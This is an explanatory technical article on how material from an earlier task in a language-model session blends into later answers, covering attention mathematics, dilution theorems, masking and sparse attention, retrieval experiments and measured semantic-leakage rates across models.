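# Context blending and semantic leakage when old and new tasks share a transformer's context

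## What a model sees when a new task begins in an old session

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the computation again. The sequence the model can use at that moment is its context window. In a chat or coding session, the window usually holds everything since the session began, so when a person finishes one task and starts another in the same session, the model's input includes both. Context blending is any unwanted mixing of the two in one output, such as when a name, a rule or a way of working from the old task appears in the answer to the new one.

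"Context blending" is a descriptive label, and researchers mostly use narrower terms. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, study "semantic leakage", in which the meaning of irrelevant words in a prompt unduly influences what a model generates. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, measure how performance changes when a conversation switches tasks. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, use "context pollution" for the spread of errors, invented facts or stylistic habits from a model's earlier replies into later ones. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) also uses "context pollution" in its subtitle, while *When Context Sticks* (2026) uses "context stickiness". These terms describe different things, so a result about one doesn't automatically hold for another. Semantic leakage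 can occur without an earlier task, since one irrelevant word in a one-line prompt is enough, and context pollution in Huang's sense concerns only what the model itself wrote.

### A reporting script, then a cleaning script

Suppose a user asks a coding model for a Python script that turns a British retailer's branch records into a monthly report. The user sets two rules, "standard library only" (only modules that come with Python) and "dates as DD/MM/YYYY". The model writes the script, runs it, gets an error, fixes it, and produces a correct report. An hour later, in the same session, the user asks for a script to clean a US sales file and mentions neither rule.

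Names and topics from the old task could carry over into the new one. For example, the cleaning script might look for a column called "branch" that the US file doesn't have.

A constraint from the old task, such as parsing dates as DD/MM/YYYY, could also carry over. If the new task uses a US file, where 03/04/2026 means March 4, the script would record the sale as April 3 without raising an error. The mistake would only become visible at a date like 03/14/2026, because there is no fourteenth month.

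The last candidate is the procedure the model used in the reporting script, which was to load the file, group the rows by month, total them, and print a summary. Cleaning a file doesn't require grouping or totals, but the new script may contain them because the old one did. Nobody stated this procedure as an instruction, and it appears in the session only as code the model wrote.

Huang and colleagues describe a similar real case. A user asked for clustering code built on UMAP, a method for reducing many-dimensional data to a few dimensions, and three turns later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming another such method. With its earlier reply in the context window, the model copied the Jaccard distance metric from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code without that reply in the window. This is a single illustrative conversation, so it doesn't show how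 often such errors happen.

### One sequence of tokens

A session appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives "just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running language models, puts it. A template converts the list of messages into that sequence and puts control tokens around each one to show who wrote it. These markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, use different markers even though they descend from the same base model. The template usually ends the sequence with a marker that opens an assistant message. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

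OpenAI documents a fuller version in its guide to the harmony response format, on which it trained its gpt-oss models. In that format the example session would run roughly as follows:

- a system message with the current date and the reasoning effort
- a developer message with the application's instructions and the definitions of the tools
- the user's request for the reporting script, with its two rules
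- the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the tool's error message and the repaired script
- the model's closing reply
- the user's request for the cleaning script
- the marker that opens a new assistant message.

The roles also determine which instruction takes priority in a conflict, in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. This order does not separate the old task from the new one, because both requests come from the user. The control tokens show who wrote a message and where it ends, but none of them marks the reporting job as finished.

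How much of the old task remains in the context depends on the product. Under the harmony format, developers should generally drop the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer, but keep it while a chain of tool calls is still running. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* describes a default in which earlier turns stay complete, and tool results and tool definitions also take up room. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models also keep earlier reasoning by default, whereas older Opus models drop it. In coding sessions, the context also includes every file the model has read and the output of every command, according to Anthropic's *Best practices*. When a conversation approaches the limit (a million tokens on many current Claude models), compaction can replace the early part with a summary.

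Someone has to separate the two tasks outside the model, in the software that assembles the input sequence. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* advises users to clear the session between tasks, which stops the software from sending irrelevant earlier material to the model.

### From the sequence to the next token

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The original translation model had six layers in each half, while GPT-3 has 96 in total.

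*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a learned matrix and "writes" by adding its result back in. A layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

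Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward network works on every position separately, so it cannot carry anything from one token to another. Self-attention does that, by letting each position take a weighted average of information from the positions it may see. For this it computes three vectors per position, all by learned projections of the residual stream: a query, which stands for what the position is looking for; a key, against which other positions match their queries; and a value, the material that gets passed on. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the operation is

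$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains one attention score for each pair of positions, which measures how well a query matches a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in each key vector, keeps the scores at a similar scale for any $d_k$. (If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$.) The term $M$ is the causal mask, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes out and Vaswani and colleagues describe in words. It adds zero to the score of every position up to the current one and minus infinity to the score of every later one. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum. The resulting attention weights sum to one and are exactly zero for later positions.

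As a made-up example, suppose the model is about to write the date format in the cleaning script, and only three earlier positions matter. After scaling, "US" in the new request scores 2, the old date rule scores 1, and a line of the old error message scores 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new request matches best, but the old rule still supplies about a quarter of the average. In a real window, thousands of positions share the total, and the spreading of weight over more and more of them is called attention dispersion. The mask doesn't exclude the old rule, because it blocks only later positions.

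The old rule's influence on the answer can differ from its attention weight of 0.24. As Elhage and colleagues point out, which positions a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves, and a value vector may contain nothing that bears on dates. The model also computes many such averages. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own projections for queries, keys and values (eight heads per layer in the base model of 2017), and adds all their results to the stream.

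After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, and another softmax turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The chosen token is then added to the sequence. If the model has just written a day-first date format into the cleaning script, that format is now part of the new task's own text, and the model can draw on it when writing every later line of the script.

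### Testing for influence

To find out whether old material affected an answer, run the new request twice, once with the old material in the window and once without it, and compare. Gupta and colleagues put this formally. Call the new request $u$ and the conversation before it $h$. If the old task is sufficiently different from the new one, the response should ideally be independent of $h$ once $u$ is fixed. To measure departures from that, they take the model's most probable answer without any history, $r^*$, and ask how much less probable the history makes it:

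$$\tau=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(r^*\mid u)}{P(r^*\mid u,h)}\right]$$

The average runs over many histories and requests. Zero means the history left the probability of the standalone answer unchanged on average, and a negative value means the history raised it. If the old session cuts that probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the logarithm is about 0.69. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can change substantially even when $\tau$ is low, because a rival answer can gain a lot of probability and overtake $r^*$ while $r^*$ itself loses little.

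The comparison takes some care because models usually sample their tokens at random, so two runs can differ even when the window is the same. Gonen and colleagues ran each prompt ten times where they could, at several levels of randomness. They compared a test prompt such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with a control prompt that lacks the first sentence. For some longer prompts, they wrote controls of similar length and structure so that the irrelevant concept would be the main difference.

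What to delete depends on what is suspected of carrying over from the old task. In the running example, deleting only the sentence with the date rule tests whether the constraint carries over, though the old script's code would still contain many day-first dates. Deleting the model's replies and keeping the user's messages is a better test of whether the procedure does. Huang and colleagues included this as one of their conditions. In others, they kept only the latest exchange, replaced each reply with a one-sentence summary, or deleted the whole history.

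### When influence is an error

The test can come out positive for both the library rule and the date rule, but the two should be judged differently. Suppose the cleaning script uses only the standard library when the old session is in the window, and imports pandas, a popular add-on for handling tables, when it isn't. This influence is probably welcome, since a user who couldn't install add-ons an hour ago most likely still can't. A model that strictly met the independence condition would fail this user. The date rule is harder to judge. It is the wrong way to parse the US file, but it may be the format the user wants for the cleaned output if that file will feed the old report.

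Written rules of precedence don't settle this. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lets context implicitly override some of its default instructions. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. For conflicts between instructions of the same rank, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the document, summarises the order as explicit instructions before implicit ones, then later before earlier. Read literally, that favours the old, explicit date rule over the hint in the word "US". But an order of precedence only helps once it is clear that both instructions apply, and it is unclear whether a rule for reports ever covered the cleaning script.

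Gonen and colleagues similarly write that the implications of semantic leakage depend on the user and the application and are not necessarily good or bad. Deleting the history isn't a safe default either. Huang and colleagues judged that 36.4% of user turns in their sample of real conversations could be answered from the current prompt alone, so most turns needed earlier context, and response quality dropped substantially when they deleted all of it. To call an instance of influence an error, one has to compare the responses with and without the earlier context and also consider what the new request required.

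### Other failures that look similar

Context blending can impair a skill without changing the model's weights. *When Context Sticks* describes an experiment by Coleman and colleagues, who chose short stories and questions that Vicuna-13B answered perfectly when each story had its own context. As they put more stories into one context, accuracy fell to around 75% with eight. A fresh context restores the skill, but it can't restore a skill lost when training on a new task changes the weights.

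A blended element has a source in the context window, as the stray "branch" column does in the old task, while a hallucination, or invented fact, need not. The two can combine when a model invents something in one reply and copies it into the next, which Huang and colleagues count as context pollution.

In both prompt injection and blending, text in the context window affects the output, but in prompt injection an attacker puts the text there on purpose. Gupta and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from the task switches they study because those switches are not malicious. In the running example, the user wrote both rules in good faith.

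The word "leakage" can also suggest a privacy breach, in which one user's data reaches another user. In context blending, the old material and the new answer belong to the same session. Attention cannot cause a privacy breach by itself, because it works only on the sequence the model has received. Another user's records would have to enter that sequence through a fault in the surrounding software, or enter the weights through training.

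## In what sense attention treats the window as flat

The context window is flat in the sense that the model has the same kind of access to every visible token. When the model writes the cleaning script, every token of the old reporting task comes before the current position, so the causal mask adds zero to its score. The model uses the same learned matrices to compute keys and values for the old task's tokens as for the new request's, scores them with the same dot product, and turns the scores into weights with the same softmax. The formula has no variable to mark a token as part of a finished task or as no longer applicable.

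A trained model may still detect from the text that a rule has expired, but the causal mask limits how it can do so. The old date rule's keys and values depend only on the tokens up to that rule, so they stay the same in every layer if the user later writes "dates are month-first now". The model then has to form a query that matches the old rule poorly, or let information from the newer sentence outweigh it. It can learn to do either in training, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

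### Equal access, unequal weight

Attention has equal access to every position in the window but can weight them unequally. In the made-up example with three positions, the weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and real heads are often far more lopsided. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measures how few of the highest-weighted tokens a model can keep without its prediction loss rising by more than 5%. In a context of 2,048 tokens of web text, the estimate was 57 tokens for a Llama model, 78 for a Qwen model and 504 for a Gemma model. The first two could therefore drop more than 95% of the tokens and stay within that limit. When the context grew eightfold, the number of tokens needed grew by a factor of 4.12 to 6.63, depending on the model and the text. The measurements cover only four context lengths, so they don't establish a general law.

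Position is one source of the inequality. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) write the score of position $j$ for a query at position $i$ as the usual query-key match plus a positional term $b_{ij}$. In ALiBi, this term is a penalty proportional to the distance between the two positions, so heads favour recent tokens, each at its own rate. RoPE, another common scheme, rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, which makes the match itself depend on distance. A preference for recent tokens helps the new request, which is always the latest text in the window. But it separates the tasks only crudely, because the last lines of the old task are nearly as recent.

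Role markers also affect the attention weights. A model can learn to give a user's message more influence than a tool's output. But the markers are tokens with keys and values like any others, and the old and new requests both carry the user's marker.

Heads also differ from each other. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find the one document that answers a query among up to 10,000 documents in its context. In a layer with 16 heads, they found six that carried the retrieval signal. Six others acted as attention sinks, putting most of their weight on tokens with little content. With $N$ documents in the window, each sink head gave the correct document $1/N$ of its weight, whatever the query. Averaging over all heads would hide both patterns.

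### How large a lead the relevant token needs

How much can a large amount of old text matter if each piece of it matches poorly? Suppose one token is relevant to the current step, such as "US" in the new request, and has score $s$. Suppose also that $n$ tokens from the old task all have the same lower score, $s-D$. Softmax gives the relevant token the weight

$$w=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n\,e^{s-D}}=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-D}}$$

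With a lead of $D=8$, the relevant token's exponential is almost 3,000 times that of any single old token. Its weight is about 0.75 with 1,000 old tokens, 0.23 with 10,000, and 0.03 with 100,000. The weight falls because more old tokens add to the denominator, even though none of them has become a better match.

Solving for the lead gives

$$D=\ln n+\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

To keep an attention weight of 0.75 with 100,000 old tokens in the context, the lead must be about 12.6, and it must grow by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in old tokens. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that, to find one item in the worst case, a model with fixed weights needs a lead that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the context length.

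Real old tokens have different scores, and the highest-scoring ones take the most weight from the relevant token. Five old tokens that trail it by 1 would reduce its weight to 0.35, a bigger loss than a thousand tokens that trail by 8 would cause. In the running example, the old date rule and a few day-first lines of code could easily matter more than pages of error messages. The formula doesn't show which old text scores that close to the relevant token, because that depends on the trained model.

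Dilution doesn't change the ratio between two tokens' weights, which is $e^{s_i-s_j}$ and doesn't depend on $n$. If 1,000 neutral lines with a score of 0 join the earlier three-position example, the weight of "US" falls from 0.67 to 0.007 and the weight of the old date rule falls from 0.24 to 0.003, but "US" still has 2.7 times the weight of the rule. As long as the scores stay the same, a longer context therefore reduces the weights of old and new material within a head by the same factor, and the added lines take up more of the average.

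### What the dispersion theorem proves

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this spreading is unavoidable under certain assumptions. Their lemma concerns softmax alone. Suppose every score lies between two constants $m$ and $M$, however many items there are, and call the difference $\delta=M-m$. Softmax may also divide all scores by a temperature $\theta>0$ before exponentiating. Then the weight $\alpha_k$ of every item satisfies

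$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta}\;\le\;\alpha_k\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

The upper bound follows from giving one item the highest possible score and all items in the denominator the lowest. The lower bound reverses this. Since $\delta$ and $\theta$ are constants, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

The theorem then shows that the scores in a transformer do have such bounds. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a fixed number of layers built from continuous functions, and softmax attention over the whole input at a temperature above zero. The proof runs in four steps:

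- A finite vocabulary has a finite set of input vectors, which fits inside a closed and bounded region.
- A feed-forward layer is continuous, so it maps that region to another closed and bounded region.
- An attention layer outputs a weighted average, which can't leave the region spanned by the vectors it averages, however many there are.
- Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed bounds for any $n$, and so do their dot products.

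By the lemma, there is then some length at which every weight in every head falls below any threshold one cares to name.

Some designs fall outside these assumptions. ALiBi's distance penalty grows without limit, so nearby tokens can keep a substantial weight even in an endless sequence. RoPE still meets the assumptions, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length and the dot products stay bounded. Veličković and colleagues list attention without normalisation, hard attention (which selects instead of averaging), local attention and discontinuous layers as ways to avoid the assumptions.

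They also show the effect in a small experiment. A model with a single attention head learned to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16 items, and was right 98.6% of the time with 16. Its accuracy fell to 89.7% with 128 items, 53.8% with 1,024, and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever attention was too spread out raised accuracy at 1,024 items to 57.7%. They call this method ad hoc and say the theorem still applies to it.

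The theorem shows only that a large enough $n$ exists, so its relevance to a real context window depends on how large $n$ has to be. The bound guarantees that no token has more than 1% of the weight once $n$ exceeds $100\,e^{\delta/\theta}$. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ in two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the average over heads was 5.69, so at a temperature of 1 the guarantee begins at about 30,000 tokens. For the head with the widest spread, $\delta$ was 14.78 and the guarantee begins at about 260 million tokens. In Gemma 7B, the widest spread was 32.74, which raises the threshold above $10^{16}$ tokens. Even these thresholds are too low, because $\delta$ should cover every possible input and these values come from one file.

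So the theorem rules out a softmax head that stays sharp at every length, but it doesn't show that any particular head is no longer sharp at 100,000 tokens. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) proves a similar bound for a different attention operator and likewise notes that the bound becomes informative only when the context is far longer than an exponential of the score range. The softmax theorem also concerns only single tokens, so the 50 tokens of a request can together hold a large share of the weight even when no single token does.

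### When dilution does no harm

A small weight on the relevant token need not change the output. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, which studies a deliberately simple memory task. Each sequence alternates instructions and bits. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" precedes a bit that doesn't matter, and after "read" the model must produce the most recently written bit. In the sequence "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the correct answer is 0.

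Like the theorem, their proof shows that attention with bounded weight matrices can't stay concentrated as sequences grow. But they point out that this doesn't necessarily affect the layer's output. A head adds up value vectors, and the learned value projection can map everything that follows "ignore" to zero. Suppose the relevant token has a weight of 0.03 and a value vector $v$, and the other 97% of the weight falls on ignored tokens. The head's output is then $0.03\,v$, which points in the same direction as $v$. Layer normalisation, which rescales vectors, can restore its length. Under this scheme the number of ignored tokens makes no difference, so dilution is harmless if the number of "write" instructions stays limited.

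This is a good reason not to infer confusion from a low attention weight, but applying it to a session raises two difficulties. The first is that, in the design Vasylenko and colleagues write out, the head's output joins the residual stream before the next normalisation. An output of $0.03\,v$ is small next to everything else in the stream, and normalising the whole sum doesn't change their relative sizes.

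The condition about "write" instructions is the bigger difficulty. An error message from the reporting script may contain nothing about date formats, so a head that looks up date formats can project it away. But the old date rule is the same type of information as the hint in "US". A projection that removed one would probably remove the other, so the choice between them has to depend on their scores.

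In Gollapudi and colleagues' retrieval experiment, the irrelevant material does resemble the relevant material. They split one layer's attention output into the part that came from the correct document and the part that came from everything else. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the correct document's part fell from 43.0 to 0.2 in length, but the whole output only shrank from 47.5 to 30.3. The correct document's share of the output dropped from 0.91 to 0.01, and material from the other documents took its place. If the value projection had removed the wrong documents, the whole output would have shrunk along with the correct document's part. Any of those documents might have been the answer to some query, so this is a hard case for the value projection, much like a sequence full of "write" instructions.

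Transformers can also fail on long inputs for reasons other than dilution. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can perform the flip-flop task exactly, but the transformers they trained made rare errors on unusual sequences. Some of those sequences consisted almost entirely of "ignore" instructions, where the value projection should have worked best. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, made no errors in any of 100 training runs. Liu and colleagues also examined a small transformer with a single attention head, trained on sequences of length 500. Early in a longer sequence, the head attended to the latest "write", but it then drifted towards recent tokens that held no information about the stored bit. They suspect that the position encoding caused this.

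### Boundaries between documents and roles

Nothing about transformers prevents a designer from adding a boundary. Developers routinely do so during training, because documents vary in length and hardware works best on sequences of equal length. They pack several documents into one sequence, and without further measures a token in one document can draw on an unrelated document before it. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) proposed a mask that blocks this for BERT, an early transformer for language understanding. *Regret Pre-training* (2026) writes the rule as a formula. Let $\phi(i)$ be the number of the document that position $i$ belongs to. The mask then contains the condition

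$$M_{ij}=-\infty\quad\text{if }\phi(i)\neq\phi(j)$$

After softmax, a token in another document has a weight of exactly zero. The mask $M$ is the same as in the attention formula, with one more reason to exclude a position. Ordinary attention has no variable like the function $\phi$.

How much such a mask slows training depends mainly on the software. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports a 4% loss of training speed with an optimised implementation, compared with 32% and 52% with two simpler ones. The benefit can be modest. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean language model, gives an average benchmark score of 44.48% with document masking and 43.38% without it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that marks each document with a segment number, restarts the position count at each boundary and lets each token attend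 only to its own document.

These masks don't separate tasks in a chat. A training conversation that moves from a report to a data-cleaning job is still one document, so all its tokens have the same $\phi$. The mask stops the model from learning to use unrelated documents, but it doesn't teach the model where one task in a conversation ends and the next begins.

A softer kind of boundary leaves all tokens visible but changes their vectors. *ASIDE* (2025) uses one to separate instructions from data. The company deploying the model labels each stretch of text, so an email service, for example, would label incoming emails as data. The model then rotates the embedding (the initial vector) of every data token by 90 degrees. The word "delete" therefore starts out as a different vector in an email than in an instruction, and the model learns in training to treat the two differently. In tests of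 eight rotation angles on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees gave the best score for separating instructions from data, at 71.4%.

In principle, the same method could mark tokens as belonging to a finished task. It would need training examples in which finished tasks are sometimes relevant and sometimes not, and software that detects when a task is finished. Relabelling would also take a lot of computation, because changing the label changes the token's initial vector, and the model would then have to recompute its stored keys and values for the old task and everything after it.

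### Attention that can give a token exactly zero

Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, however poor the match. Some alternatives do. Vasylenko and colleagues study a family of functions called $\alpha$-entmax, which computes the weight of an item with score $z_i$ as

$$\left[(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\right]_+^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

The plus sign means that negative values become zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function turns into softmax. Larger values of $\alpha$ produce more zeros.

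The earlier example had scores of 2 for "US", 1 for the old date rule and 0 for the error message. With $\alpha=1.5$, the weights become 0.83, 0.17 and exactly 0. With $\alpha=2$, they become 1, 0 and 0. Adding a thousand more error messages with a score of 0 would leave these weights unchanged, whereas under softmax each added token reduces the weight on the others. In a synthetic recall task, a version of entmax that also adjusts its scaling to the context length reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens after training on sequences of 64 tokens.

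Computing entmax over every token is slow, so practical systems often select blocks of text first. Many keep a fixed number of blocks for every query, which may be too many for an easy step and too few for a hard one. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) uses entmax to choose a variable number of blocks and applies ordinary softmax inside them. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 16,000 tokens of context, this method skipped about 75% of the blocks and scored 83.6% on RULER, a set of long-context tests, compared with 85.3% for full attention. Models can evidently ignore most of the window in such tests and score only slightly lower.

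Sparse attention gives zero weight to tokens with low scores, but an expired rule may have a high score. With $\alpha=1.5$ in the example, the irrelevant error message gets zero weight, while the old date rule keeps a weight of 0.17. Sharper attention can also focus on the wrong token. Liu and colleagues added training penalties that pushed heads towards sparse attention. This cut flip-flop errors by about a factor of ten but never to zero, and some of the resulting heads focused strongly on the wrong position.

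### Length-aware softmax and a million tokens

Another remedy keeps softmax but enlarges score differences as the context grows. If a relevant token leads by $D$, multiplying all scores by $c\ln n$ turns the lead into $c\,D\ln n$. The weight from the earlier formula becomes

$$w=\frac{1}{1+n^{\,1-cD}}$$

As long as $cD$ is greater than 1, the weight no longer falls as $n$ grows. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified model and find that logarithmic scaling is the threshold between two failures. Weaker scaling makes all token vectors collapse towards a single direction, and stronger scaling stops tokens from exchanging information. They present this as a justification for the scaling already used in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework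 for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right rate isn't always logarithmic and depends on how many competitors score close to the top.

Gollapudi and colleagues tested this remedy, along with sparse attention, at about a million tokens. They trained their model on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, many of them chosen because they resembled a correct answer. The measure was how often the model's first answer named the correct document. They compared the unmodified model with four variants:

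- a learned sink, which adds a constant to the softmax denominator so that a head can leave part of its weight unused
- SSMax, which multiplies the scores by a learned constant times the logarithm of the number of documents
- routing, which scores all documents at layer 16 and lets only the best 256 take part in attention from the next layer on
- SSMax and routing together.

They also trained a conventional search system, called a dense retriever, from the same base model. It turns each document into a single vector and compares that vector with the query, so the documents never share a softmax while they are being encoded.

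| Correct first answers (%) | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 documents | HotpotQA, 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 95.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Learned sink | 96.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| SSMax | 95.5 | 16.5 | 56.8 |
| Routing | 96.0 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| SSMax and routing | 95.5 | 20.5 | 72.5 |
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 20.2 | 79.5 |

These values are from the paper's results table. The figures in its text for the two SSMax variants differ from these by up to two points, which doesn't affect the overall pattern.

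The dense retriever's fall from 95.5% to 20.2% on MS MARCO shows that the larger collection was much harder to search by any method, so attention can't explain the whole collapse. Comparing rows is more informative. At 10,000 documents, SSMax and routing close most or nearly all of the gap between the unmodified model and the dense retriever. The sink barely helps, because adding a constant to the denominator doesn't restore the correct document's weight.

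Measurements inside the model also show that the larger number of documents explains only part of the drop in attention to the correct one. In the margin formula, the log odds, $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$, equal $D-\ln n$, so a collection 20 times larger should reduce them by $\ln 20$, or 3.0, with $D$ unchanged. In the six retrieval heads they fell by 7.9. The remaining 4.9 came from a smaller lead, $D$, as the correct document's score dropped relative to the others. Its attention share fell from 0.82 to 0.002, whereas the larger number of documents alone would have reduced it to about 0.20.

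SSMax only partly repaired this. Its formula assumes that the correct document's score keeps a constant lead over the others, but SSMax raised the competing documents' scores even more than the correct one's. At 10,000 documents, the correct document's share of attention was still only 0.019. This was enough to bring accuracy on MS MARCO to 16.5%, which is another sign that attention weight is not the same as usefulness.

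Gollapudi and colleagues also tested on LIMIT, a benchmark of short biographies on which dense retrievers do badly. With 10,000 biographies, SSMax and routing together found a correct one 13.5% of the time, against 2.9% for the dense retriever and 1.3% for SSMax alone. The results still fell as the collection grew. All of these modifications were tested on small models trained for one narrow task, and Gollapudi and colleagues found that this training reduced the model's general abilities. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model without that training, also fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO as the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, but this drop can't show whether its attention failed in the same way.

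SSMax and routing both help the model find text that matches the current query. In a session with two tasks, this is their most important limit, because they would help the model find the old British date rule as well as the date rule for the US file.

### Why a hard mask between tasks also blocks reuse

A mask between tasks would completely stop the old date rule from affecting the cleaning script. If $\phi(i)$ is the number of the task instead of the document, the script's tokens can't attend to any token of the reporting task in any head or layer, so nothing from the old task can reach the new answer through the network. If the position count also restarts, the result is the same as deleting the old task from the window, except that its tokens still take up memory.

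That would also remove everything the user wants to keep. When writing the cleaning script, the model couldn't use the rule about the standard library, the location of the files, or the fix for the first script's error. If the user wrote "save it in the same folder as before", the model couldn't tell which folder that was. Such references are common, since most user turns in the conversations that Huang, Choshen and colleagues sampled needed earlier context.

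A partial mask doesn't resolve this. In Gollapudi and colleagues' model, the documents can't attend to each other, but the query can attend to all of them. In a session, the same mask would keep old tasks from mixing with one another but still let the new request use any of them. The causal mask already prevents the new task from changing the old one's vectors. The only path left to block runs from the old task to the new answer, and blocking it would also prevent wanted reuse.

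Someone would also have to decide where the boundary goes before the model starts to answer. In the running example, the user gave the date rule and the library rule in the same message. A mask that blocked the date rule and kept the library rule would have to split that message, which would be possible only if something had already worked out which rule still applied.

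## How irrelevant words affect the output

One irrelevant word can change a model's answer even in a two-sentence prompt. When Gonen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", it answered "school bus driver". In another example, the prompt described a man who likes koalas, and the output gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. In a third, the prompt said a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, and the output said she stayed at home the next day with a hurt ankle. These are examples of semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt has an undue influence on the output. Gonen and colleagues count the influence as undue if the prompt and the output are more closely related in meaning than "would be expected in natural distributions".

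### How the leak rate works

For the school bus driver, the irrelevant concept is "yellow" and the control prompt is "He works as a". Suppose the model completes the control with "teacher". An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, then measures how close "yellow" is to each answer. With $c$ for the concept, $t$ for the answer to the test prompt and $k$ for the answer to the control, the pair's score is

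$$L=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(c,t)>\mathrm{sim}(c,k)\\ 0.5 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(c,t)=\mathrm{sim}(c,k)\\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(c,t)<\mathrm{sim}(c,k)\end{cases}$$

The leak rate is the average score over all pairs, as a percentage. If the concept had no effect, each answer in a pair would be the closer one about equally often, so the rate would be about 50%.

A rate of 75% can arise when half of the pairs always leak and the other half come out at random, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the answers show leakage. The score also doesn't measure the size of the difference, so an answer only slightly closer to "yellow" counts as much as "school bus driver".

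Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts by hand on subjects such as colours, animals, food, songs and occupations. They chose concepts with clear associations and prompts that invite short answers, which are easier to judge. Some prompts contain idioms, and others contain names with a literal meaning, such as Cedar or Ocean. Because they designed the prompts to provoke leakage, the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

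### Results for 13 models from 2023 and 2024

All 13 models showed semantic leakage. The table gives their leakage rates as measured by BERTScore, one of the study's three similarity measures, averaged over four temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model samples tokens). Base models have only been trained to predict text, while instruction-tuned models have been trained further to follow requests.

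| Leak rate (%) | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 76.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 | – | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | – | 76.9 |

Every instruction-tuned Llama model leaked more than its base version, although the difference for Llama 2 13B was not statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards answers with more specific content, but they didn't test this. The leakage rate depends heavily on the similarity measure. GPT-4's rate was 61.2% with one measure and 84.4% with another, so only rates from the same measure are comparable.

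Llama models generally leaked more at lower temperatures and leaked most at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. The GPT models showed no clear trend.

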